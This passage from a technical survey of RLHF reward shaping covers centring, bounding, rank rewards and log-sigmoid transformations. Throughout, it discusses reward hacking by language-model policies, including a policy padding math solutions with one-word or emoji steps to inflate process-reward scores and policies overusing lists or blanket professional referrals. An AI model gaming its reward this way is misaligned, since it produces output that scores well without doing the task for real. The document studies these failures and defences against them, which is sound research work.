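*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses the known correct answer to each prompt as the reference. This also avoids sampling, but it requires a correct answer for every training prompt. The paper warns against showing that answer to the critic. Because the policy has to write without seeing the answer, the critic's predictions could then push the policy away from its best direction, even if they were accurate.

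### The policy's own responses as a baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues take the reference from the policy being trained. They sample k responses to a prompt and compare each one with the average of the others:

A_i = R(y_i) − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R(y_j).

The resulting algorithm is called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). Leaving out a response's own score makes the baseline independent of that response, which, as Lambert explains, keeps the average update exactly right. GRPO's group average includes that score, but this only multiplies each difference by (k − 1)/k. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the best response is 2.5 above the average of the others and 2 above the group average.

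RLOO needs several fresh responses per prompt throughout training, and Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge the extra sampling time. Unlike references from the SFT model, all of these responses also train the policy. They also describe a moving average of all past rewards, which needs no extra samples but is the same for every prompt, so it cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts. They consider the leave-one-out baseline much more effective, and they report that RLOO beat PPO on all their datasets and models. That comparison changes the whole algorithm, so it gives little evidence about the effect of centring alone.

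A leave-one-out average would be a poor reference to subtract before a sigmoid. It would rise as the policy improved, so typical responses would stay near zero, where the curve is steepest. The reward would never flatten, and saturation could not restrain the policy as intended. A reference from the SFT model stays fixed as the policy's rewards rise above it. Shen and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which the policy from one round of training generates the references for the next. Each new round would then start on the steep part of the curve again.

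### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues studied centring without a curve before Fu and colleagues proposed Preference as Reward. Their method begins with an offline step, in which the SFT model writes k responses to every training prompt and the reward model scores them. PPO then trains on what they call the contrastive reward:

r_RL(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ_j r(x, y_j^base).

They support it with a theorem about a simplified case in which every reward is either 0 or 1. Let r* be the true quality of the policy's response, c₀ the probability that the reward model gives a bad response a 1, and c₁ the probability that it gives a good one a 0. With a single baseline response, the theorem states that

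E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · Pr(r ≠ r_base) · (2·Pr(r* = 1) − 1).

Shen and colleagues read the first factor as a penalty for uncertainty, since prompts on which the reward model makes many mistakes count for less. But raw rewards already have this property. If a share p of the policy's responses is truly good, the average raw reward is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)·p, so increasing p raises the reward less on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. Subtracting a fixed baseline cannot add to that effect. The proof also assumes that the two scores are as likely to agree when the policy's response is good as when it is bad. So the theorem gives little reason to expect any benefit from centring other than less noise.

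The experiments are more favourable. They used Llama 7B and three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH-RLHF), OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts, and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). GPT-4 compared each response with one from ordinary PPO, and Shen and colleagues counted a tie when its verdict depended on the order of the two responses. In the human-assisted evaluation, three annotators voted on the pairs that GPT-4 left undecided. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the contrastive reward.

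| Task | Human-assisted: win / tie / loss | GPT-4: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| Safety (PKU) | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

The contrastive reward wins more often than it loses in every row, but some of the human-assisted figures contain errors. The figures for summaries add up to 103. For helpfulness, the paper elsewhere gives 48.0, 22.5 and 29.5 for what appears to be the same comparison, which reduces the lead from 23 points to 18.5.

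The contrastive reward also beat PPO when scored by two public reward models not used in training, but by very different margins. On HH-RLHF, its win rate was 54.4 per cent under one model and 77.2 per cent under the other. In another test, with Mistral-7B, attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded on average 11.6 per cent of the time with PPO and 4.3 per cent with the contrastive reward. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, hardly changed (6.88 and 6.90).

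More reference responses seemed to help. In the human-assisted evaluation of helpfulness, the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 points with one reference to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. For harmlessness it went from 15.7 to 11.7 to 17.7. For summaries the reported leads are 3, 15 and 28 points, although the win and loss rates printed beside the first two show more losses than wins. Each of these tasks had only 100 test prompts, so the standard error of a lead is roughly 7 to 9 points, which is too large to establish how many references are enough.

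These gains also cannot be credited to centring alone, because Shen and colleagues rescaled the reward as well. They found that the usual practice of dividing rewards by a running standard deviation slowed learning, so they removed it. They then multiplied the centred reward by

λ = (running mean of the raw reward) / (running mean of the centred reward).

This λ is unrelated to the setting that Ahmadian and colleagues varied. If raw scores average 4 and centred scores average 1, λ is 4, which changes the optimum in the same way as cutting the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0125. Early in training, when the policy still resembles the SFT model, the centred average is close to zero, so λ could become very large. The contrastive policy may therefore have trained under a different effective KL penalty from the PPO policy.

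Shen and colleagues also report that their method raised scores most on prompts where the SFT model had scored poorly, which they interpret as progress on difficult prompts. But they sorted the prompts by raw score, so the low-scoring group may include prompts that are not difficult and just have a low offset.

### Testing the centring and the curve separately

Fu and colleagues varied the number of references in Preference as Reward from one to ten, training Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The proxy reward and the win rate followed similar curves in every case. A sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference, did much worse than the version with one reference. Tanh, another S-shaped function, also gave higher win rates when they centred the score first.

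One reference per prompt can be enough, even though an unlucky one can distort the reward for that prompt. The policy trains on about 33,000 prompts, so references that are too low on some will partly offset those that are too high on others. Most of the SFT model's responses probably also score close enough to one another to stay on the steep part of the sigmoid. A developer can therefore start with one reference per prompt instead of ten, at least with a similar model and dataset.

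The ablation shows that the sigmoid needs centring, but it doesn't show what centring does alone. Fu and colleagues compare their method with seven others. Three change the reward model, three standardise, clip or rescale the raw score, and one uses the log-sigmoid of a centred score. None of the seven trains directly on the centred score.

In an ablation by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, centring alone had no detectable effect. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores, and the two together did better.

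A sigmoid of the raw score could fail because offsets differ between prompts, or because zero is the wrong centre for the whole dataset. Subtracting the average score over all prompts before applying the sigmoid would fix only the second problem, and would not need a reference for each prompt. Neither ablation tests this, so the benefit of a separate reference for each prompt remains unmeasured.

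## Keeping the reward within bounds

Centring gives the reward a sensible zero, but a centred score can still rise without limit, and a policy trained on it gains from every increase. A bound removes that gain beyond some level. Developers can fix the level in advance, adjust it to the scores seen during training, or derive it from the SFT model's responses.

### A fixed ceiling

The simplest bound is min(r, c), which leaves scores below c unchanged and counts every higher score as c. The table shows the optimal policy at β = 1 when this bound is applied to the earlier example, in which ordinary, good and hacked responses score 0, 2 and 8 and make up 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent of the reference model's outputs.

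| Ceiling c | Ordinary | Good | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 41.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 44.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.0% | 0.2% |

A ceiling of 5 removes most of the hack's share, although the hack still outscores the good response. With a ceiling of 2, the hack and the good response tie. A ceiling of 1 also cuts the reward for good responses, and their share falls by almost half. The best ceiling is therefore the score of the best honest answers, but the developer does not know that score.

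The cap c is harder to choose because each prompt's scores have a different offset. With c = 5, the policy can gain nothing on a prompt whose ordinary answers already score 5, but it can gain eight points on one whose ordinary answers score −3. Subtracting the reference reward first, as in min(r − r_ref, c), lets the policy gain up to c points over the reference on every prompt.

Fu and colleagues tested a ceiling on the uncentred score. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for two epochs (passes through the training prompts), with different ceilings, including 5.0, and with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1. Lowering the ceiling reduced the final proxy reward and raised the win rate, much as raising the KL coefficient did. They report the results as curves without win-rate figures, so it is hard to say which change helped more. This is still the most direct test of a bound, because a ceiling doesn't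 change the scores below it, whereas a sigmoid also shrinks ordinary scores and so strengthens the effective KL penalty everywhere.

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed locating the point where the reward model stops being reliable and training only up to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and adapts it from rule-based rewards to a learned reward model. The developer first trains policies on the proxy reward with no KL penalty and plots their proxy scores against a gold model's scores. The proxy score at which the gold score peaks becomes the target, θ. A further run then keeps the policy as close to the reference model as it can while holding the average proxy score at θ. In the usual Lagrangian form, the policy maximises

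−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ(E[r] − θ),

and the weight λ rises while the average is below θ and falls when it is above.

For any fixed positive λ, this is ordinary RLHF with β = 1/λ, so the method chooses the KL coefficient automatically. However, it limits the average score, not the score of each response. In the example, the optimal policy with an average score of about 1.6 writes hacks 14 per cent of the time, and they contribute more than two-thirds of that average, even though the target is below the 2 that a good response scores. Finding θ also requires a gold model or a lot of human evaluation.

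### Bounds that move during training

Fu and colleagues compared three transformations that use running statistics of the proxy reward, with μ for the mean and s for the standard deviation:

- Meanstd: (r − μ) / s
- Clip: r, limited to the range from μ − s to μ + s
- Minmax: (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Meanstd shifts and rescales the scores without bounding them, so a response eight points above the average still gets four times the reward of a response two points above it. At any given moment, it acts like a change in the KL coefficient.

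Clip caps the reward at one standard deviation above the mean score, so the cap rises as the policy raises its average score, whether honestly or by hacking. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cap is then 1, and responses scoring 3 and 4.5 both earn 1. If training raises the mean to 4 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the cap becomes 5, and the response scoring 4.5 earns more than the one scoring 3.

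Minmax keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and gives a 1 to the highest score found so far. When the policy finds a higher score, that score earns the 1 and the rewards for all other scores shrink. The reward rises linearly with the score up to that maximum, so the highest-scoring response earns the full reward even if it is a hack.

Dividing by the range also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. If scores have run from −5 to 5, a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.05 on raw scores, between the two coefficients in the ceiling experiment. A single extreme score would widen the range for the rest of the run and strengthen the penalty further. The stronger penalty could account for some of Minmax's success.

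In the experiments, Meanstd and Clip failed to prevent reward hacking within one epoch. Minmax reduced it, but its win rate fell during a second epoch. The win rate also fell with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and has no running bounds. A rising maximum would explain the fall with Minmax, but ordinary over-optimisation could explain both.

### When a KL penalty fails

One theoretical argument for bounding the reward concerns rare, extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and examines whether a KL penalty can stop a policy from exploiting the error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Let F̄(t) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above t. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if F̄ shrinks more slowly than any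 exponential, that is, if e^(at)·F̄(t) goes to infinity for every positive a.

Their proof constructs a policy that cheats cheaply. Take all the responses that score above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. Since each scores more than t, together they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log((c/t) / F̄(t)).

The table works this out for c = 10, with one heavy and one light tail.

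| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL if F̄(t) = t⁻³ (heavy) | KL if F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality stays close to its starting level, since nearly all the outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where the policy scores extremely well under the KL-penalised objective but is no more useful than the model it started from.

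The KL penalty can work when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit if the reward error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

Bounding the reward prevents a small KL divergence from producing a large gain in average reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the change in the average to √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.0003 can therefore raise the average reward by at most about 0.012.

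The bound has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead takes the sigmoid of the average reward. A few enormous scores can push that average onto the flat part of the curve, after which the policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence from the reference model to almost zero. Every near-optimal policy then has roughly the same quality as the reference model.

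Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to RLHF. The small model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a slight skew towards high values.

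Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimisation method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03 points.

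These measurements weaken the heavy-tail argument as an explanation of hacking in current reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton still saw true quality fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors depend on quality, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad, but they cannot exclude heavy tails that their search missed or heavier tails in future reward models. A bound is an easy safeguard against both, though it can do harm when extreme values are real. Clipping a trading agent's rewards, for example, would remove its incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

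### Ranking against reference responses

Limiting the reward to a range of 1 gives no practical protection by itself when the KL coefficient β is small. The optimal policy can still make a single response up to exp(1/β) times more likely than it is under the reference model, which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ times at β = 0.005. This worst case requires one very rare response to score near the top of the range and almost everything else to score near the bottom. A reward based on ranks prevents this by spreading the reference model's responses evenly over the range.

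A rank reward is the share of the SFT model's responses to the same prompt that the policy's response outscores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define it as

q(x, y) = Pr(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from the reference model.

If no two responses tie, the ranks of the reference model's own responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for any prompt and any reward model. The normalising constant Z is then the average of exp(q/β) over that range:

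Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

For a response at the very top, exp(1/β)/Z is approximately 1/β when β is small, so at β = 0.005 the optimal policy can make it 200 times more likely, instead of e²⁰⁰ times. By the same calculation, top-ranked responses that make up a fraction p of the reference model's outputs make up about 1 − exp(−p/β) of the optimal policy's. If hacks are the top 0.1 per cent, their share is 18 per cent at β = 0.005, and if they are the top 1 per cent, it is 86 per cent. Their share still depends strongly on how common they are, but not on how far they outscore everything else.

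Matrenok and colleagues had another reason for wanting the exact value of Z, which lets them train a policy by regression on single responses, with q − β·log Z as the target for β·log(π/π_ref). With raw scores, they would have to estimate Z from samples, and rare high scores would dominate the estimate. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples.

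In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use rank rewards with PPO. Before training, they sample K responses to each prompt from the SFT model and score them. The shaped reward is the share of these that the policy's response beats, with a tie counting as half a win. Any strictly increasing change to the reward model's scores leaves this share unchanged, so it needs no separate centring. They prove that, with 95 per cent probability, the estimated rank of every response to a prompt is within √(log 40 / (2K)) of its true value. This bound is 0.14 for K = 100, the value they use, and would be 0.43 for K = 10.

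A finite sample also caps the reward, because every response that beats all K references gets the maximum of 1. Suppose 1 per cent of the SFT model's responses to a prompt beat all the references, and a tenth of those are hacks. The hacks get the same reward as the other top responses, so they can't make up more than 10 per cent of the optimal policy's outputs at any β. This protection fails if one of the references is a hack, since only other hacks can then beat them all.

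Preference as Reward resembles a rank reward with a softer comparison. Both average over reference responses, but a rank reward counts each comparison as an outright win or loss, which makes it sensitive to noise when the SFT model's responses are nearly equal. If those responses all score within 0.1 of each other, ranking stretches that difference over the range from 0 to 1, while the sigmoid in Preference as Reward changes by only 0.025.

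Balashankar and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 S for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. They trained with KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.09 and used a larger reward model to judge the answers. At equal KL distances, rank rewards gave higher win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness than PPO on raw scores and three other methods. For summarisation, rank rewards did about as well as the best of those methods. Because the KL distances were equal, a stronger effective penalty cannot explain the gain. But ranking also removes each prompt's offset and evens out the spread of its scores, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from bounding the reward.

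They also found that their method performed similarly to GRPO. Rank rewards need no extra sampling once training begins, but scoring 100 references for every prompt beforehand takes considerable compute.

### Bounded rewards and the critic

Fu and colleagues give another reason for a bound, which is that very large rewards make the critic harder to train. They support this with a theorem about the return, G_t = Σ γ^(l−t) r_l, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from token t onwards. If every reward r_l lies between −1 and 1, then

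Var[G_t] ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

If every reward is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the discounted return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), an interval of width 2/(1 − γ). By Popoviciu's inequality, the variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of the squared width of its range, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

In their experiments γ is 0.999, which makes the bound 1,000,000. The bound is this loose because it allows a reward close to 1 at every token of an endless response, whereas the reward model scores each response once. Ignoring the KL penalties, a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and raw scores between −10 and 10 have a variance of at most 100. The limit for raw scores is 400 times higher but still far below the theorem's bound, so the theorem cannot explain why raw scores would cause problems for the critic and shaped ones would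 not.

Fu and colleagues recorded steadier critic-loss curves with Preference as Reward, and these are better evidence. The absence of large swings is more informative than a lower loss, which would mean little by itself because squared errors shrink whenever the rewards do. For example, if a critic's predictions are off by a tenth of the reward range, its squared error is 0.01 for rewards between 0 and 1 and 4 for rewards between −10 and 10.

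Even so, the curves do not prove that the bound caused the stability. The policy trained on raw scores was also hacking its reward, and a rapidly changing policy is harder for any critic to follow. The PPO implementation also limits how far the critic's predictions can usefully move from their earlier values in one update, and it caps the size of the gradients. Both limits take effect sooner when rewards are large, which a developer could avoid by dividing the rewards by a constant.

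Meanstd standardises rewards, which keeps their typical size near 1, yet the policy still hacked its reward. This suggests that scale is not the only problem. But a running mean also causes a separate problem. As the mean rises, the same response earns less and less, so the critic has to keep relearning its value.

### Bounded steps can add up to an unbounded total

The theorem's limit is huge because many small rewards add up. This becomes a practical problem when training rewards intermediate steps as well as finished responses. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in mathematics in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used a process reward model, which gives each step of a solution a score of at most 1. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on the sum of these scores plus a reward for a correct final answer.

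The policy learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it solved the problem in a few steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added "steps" consisting of a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and reached a total score of 146. In the main experiments, a correct answer received a reward of 5, so 34 meaningless steps scoring 0.15 each would bring more reward than solving the problem.

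The reward model's training may have contributed. The researchers labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A pointless step can pass that test because it does not prevent a later attempt from succeeding.

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two ways to bound the total. Their Clip, which is unrelated to the running version, replaces the score r_k of step k with

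min(r_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose something. The subtraction is essential. With η = 0.9, a hundred filler steps scoring 0.15 cost the policy 75 points, whereas a simple ceiling of 0.9 on each step would still pay 15 points for them.

Their other method, Delta, rewards a step by the difference between its score and the next step's. In a solution of K steps, each step k up to K − 2 gets r_k − r_(k+1), step K − 1 gets its full score, and the last step gets no step reward, only the reward for a correct answer. For scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the step rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the score of the first step, because the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping. From any step before the last, the remaining step rewards, including that step's, add up to that step's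 score, so adding later steps cannot increase the total.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks the most likely token (greedy) and when it samples.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
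| With standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| With standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| With Clip, after 5 epochs | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta, after 5 epochs | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With Clip and Delta, after 5 epochs | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Training on raw step scores ruined the policy within one epoch, although no single score could exceed 1. Standardising the scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, as one would expect, because steps that score above the mean still earn a positive reward and repeating them still increases the total reward. In tests on artificially padded solutions, a fixed penalty per step and normalisation by length also gave some padded versions more reward than the correct solution.

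Clip and Delta prevented the collapse in all the runs reported here. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, lists both as defences against repetition and excessive length. The evidence that bounded step scores also improve the policy is weaker. For this model, Clip and Delta together beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point with greedy decoding. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested six models, and all but Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct showed a gain with greedy decoding.

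## Reward curves that rise fast and then flatten

A hard ceiling and a sigmoid can have the same maximum but reward ordinary improvements very differently because their slopes differ. Training pushes hardest to raise a response's centred score z where the curve is steepest.

### Slopes above and below the reference

The sigmoid σ(z) has a slope of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the log-sigmoid log σ(z) has a slope of 1 − σ(z).

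| Centred score z | Raw score | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid's slope equals the log-sigmoid's slope multiplied by σ(z). Well above the reference, σ(z) is close to 1, so the two slopes are nearly equal. Both are also small there, so the policy gains little reward by raising a high score further. As the score falls below the reference, σ(z) shrinks towards 0, so the sigmoid flattens again while the log-sigmoid's slope approaches that of the raw score.

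Suppose the policy improves a terrible answer from a score of −6 to −4. The log-sigmoid reward rises by 1.98, almost as much as the raw score, while the sigmoid reward rises by only 0.016. Going from −6 to 0, the score of an ordinary answer, still adds 0.498 under the sigmoid, so a policy that sometimes produces an ordinary answer is clearly rewarded for it. But if every attempt at a prompt is bad and the policy can only improve in small steps, the sigmoid gives it almost no reward for improving.

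The sigmoid also suppresses bad answers less than raw scores or the log-sigmoid do. This comparison sets β for each curve so that a response scoring 2 gains the same advantage over one scoring 0 as it does with raw scores and β = 1. The optimal policy then cuts the odds of a response scoring −4, relative to one scoring 0, by a factor of about 13 with the sigmoid, 55 with raw scores and more than 100,000 with the log-sigmoid. With the sigmoid, even a response scoring −20 has its odds cut by a factor of only 14. This matters to developers who worry mainly about rare, very bad answers.

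The log-sigmoid, however, has no lower bound. A response scoring 20 below the reference gets a reward of about −20, while responses at or above the reference get between −0.69 and 0. If the critic predicts the reward at the reference, −0.69, its squared error on the low-scoring response is about 373, compared with 0.25 under the sigmoid. A single response that is garbled, or that the reward model scores far too low, can therefore dominate an update.

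### Testing different curves

To test their rule that the reward should rise fast and then flatten, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on several S-shaped curves, including the steeper sigmoids σ(2z) and σ(3z), tanh, and a fifth-degree polynomial that approximates an S-curve. They also tried σ(3(z − 3)), which stays almost flat at first and rises abruptly around a score of 3. The table shows most of these curves applied to the earlier example, in which ordinary, good and hacked responses score 0, 2 and 8.

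| Curve | Slope at z = 0 | Ordinary to good | Good to hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(z) | 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| σ(2z) | 0.50 | 0.482 | 0.018 |
| σ(3z) | 0.75 | 0.498 | 0.002 |
| tanh(z) | 1.00 | 0.964 | 0.036 |
| σ(3(z − 3)) | 0.0004 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

The late-rising curve gave low win rates early in training and reward hacking later, and its slopes are consistent with both results. Near zero, a one-point improvement in score adds only enough reward to offset about 0.07 units of KL divergence at a coefficient of 0.005, so the penalty holds the policy close to its starting point. Once some responses score 2 or 3, the reward climbs steeply, and moving from a good response to a hacked one raises it twenty times as much as moving from an ordinary response to a good one.

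Fu and colleagues also measured where the reward model becomes less informative. They compared the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's response beats the SFT model's with the policy's win rate, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, and then the relationship weakened. A single response has a predicted probability of 0.8 when its centred score is 1.39, and more than 99 per cent of the late-rising curve's climb lies above that score.

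This measurement could also be an argument against the plain sigmoid, which still has 64 per cent of its maximum slope at 1.39, compared with 6 per cent for σ(3z). If the reward model can distinguish good answers from better ones only up to 1.39, a steeper sigmoid would suit it better. But win rates are averages over many responses, so 0.8 may not be the right limit for each one.

Fu and colleagues plot the results of the curve experiment but do not rank the early-rising curves, and they call the best speed of rise an open question. Two of their curves, tanh and the sigmoid σ, have the same shape, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. They differ mainly in scale, so comparing those two runs would not show the effect of curvature.

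The late-rising curve also differs from the plain sigmoid in two ways, since its steep part lies far from the starting point and its bends are sharper. Its failure is good evidence against a curve that starts flat, but weaker evidence that the reward must flatten gradually. A comparison with the centred ceiling min(z, c) would have tested the need for gradual flattening more directly.

### The log-sigmoid as a probability of being good

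Wang, Nagpal and colleagues started from the goal that the policy should write good responses, and worked out which reward leads to that. The reward they derived happened to follow a fast-then-slow curve.

Let G be the event that a response is good. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the reference model's good responses:

π_ref(y | x, G) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y).

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues take this as the target for training, and raise P(G | x, y) to the power 1/β to control how strongly it counts. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies π_ref(y | x) by exp(u/β), where u is the shaped reward. The two distributions match if

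u(x, y) = log P(G | x, y).

A response counts as "good" here if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(z), so the shaped reward is log σ(z). This is called the log-sigmoid-centred transformation (LSC).

At β = 1, one could produce the target distribution by sampling responses from the SFT model, having an annotator compare each with the reference, and keeping the winners. A smaller β requires more wins. At β = 0.05, a response must win twenty independent comparisons to be kept. An ordinary response with a score of 0 is kept about once in a million attempts, and a good one with a score of 2 is kept 8 per cent of the time. The coefficients that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used for helpfulness correspond to between 7 and 49 comparisons.

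It also explains why the log-sigmoid gives nearly the same reward to the two responses in the earlier example, which beat the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the odds of producing the better response rather than the other rise only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's probabilities are correct, so it doesn't account for reward hacking. It gives a hack scoring 8 a 0.9997 probability of being good, and the hack passes the twenty-comparison test 99 per cent of the time. In the running example, the hack ends up as 11 per cent of the policy's outputs at β = 0.05. The log-sigmoid limits the damage only because a response's probability of winning can't exceed 1.

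The reference score determines where the curve bends. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues advise choosing a score that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile. If SFT scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a typical response starts about one point below that reference, where the slope is 0.74. The slope would be 0.5 if the reference were the mean.

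### Results with a single reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested LSC on Anthropic's helpfulness data (about 44,000 comparisons) and harmlessness data (about 42,000). They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for PPO. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. For each type of reward, they trained with eight KL coefficients on helpfulness and six on harmlessness.

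Two models judged the answers. T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, counted a win when a response beat the 85th percentile of the SFT model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. PaLM-2 medium compared each response with a random one from the SFT model, giving eight verdicts for each order of the pair. T5-XXL may have learned the same flaws from the data as the reward model used in training, so it helps that LSC's higher win rates also appear with PaLM-2 as the judge.

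The trained policies' scores are consistent with the slopes of the curve. At similar KL distances, the LSC policies produced fewer very high scores and fewer very low scores than policies trained on raw scores. A simple cap on the reward would explain only the reduction in very high scores. Putting less weight on improving responses that were already good would be expected to reduce the very low scores too.

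Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also counted two patterns that the reward models scored highly. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists. Those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told the user to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, whatever the question. Both patterns were much less common with LSC. The counts are crude, since a list or a referral is sometimes appropriate, but they don't rely on another model to judge the answers.

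Fu and colleagues later got a much weaker result from LSC. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, was 47.6 per cent against the SFT model. But their KL coefficient was a quarter of the smallest one that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used for helpfulness.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers often want responses to be good in more than one way, and usually train on a weighted sum of raw scores. A very high score for one property can then make up for failure in another. Suppose response A beats its references 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Response B wins 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. The centred scores are

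- A: 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39
- B: −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 (after rounding).

The sums are equal, so training on them leaves the odds of A against B where they started. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues propose adding log-sigmoids instead:

u(x, y) = Σ_i log σ(z_i).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so u becomes the log of the probability that the response is good in every respect. That probability is 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so at β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.8.

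The slopes lead to the same preference. B has a slope of 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.01 on harmlessness, so a small gain in helpfulness adds 55 times as much reward as an equal gain in harmlessness. The incentive to improve the weaker property adjusts automatically for each response.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement of helpfulness is independent of the judgement of harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses. The assumption fails when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. If a developer trains on two almost identical helpfulness rewards, a response with a probability of 0.7 on each is good on both about 70 per cent of the time, but the product is 49 per cent, and the sum counts helpfulness twice. The formula also does not help with errors that the reward models share, because a response that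 they all overrate still scores well on every reward.

LSC needs no weights to combine rewards, since the reference values already balance them. Lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on helpfulness. For PPO on both rewards, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the SFT model's scores. They used a higher reference in the single-reward runs, which lack the conflict between the two goals that already keeps the policy from saturating too early.

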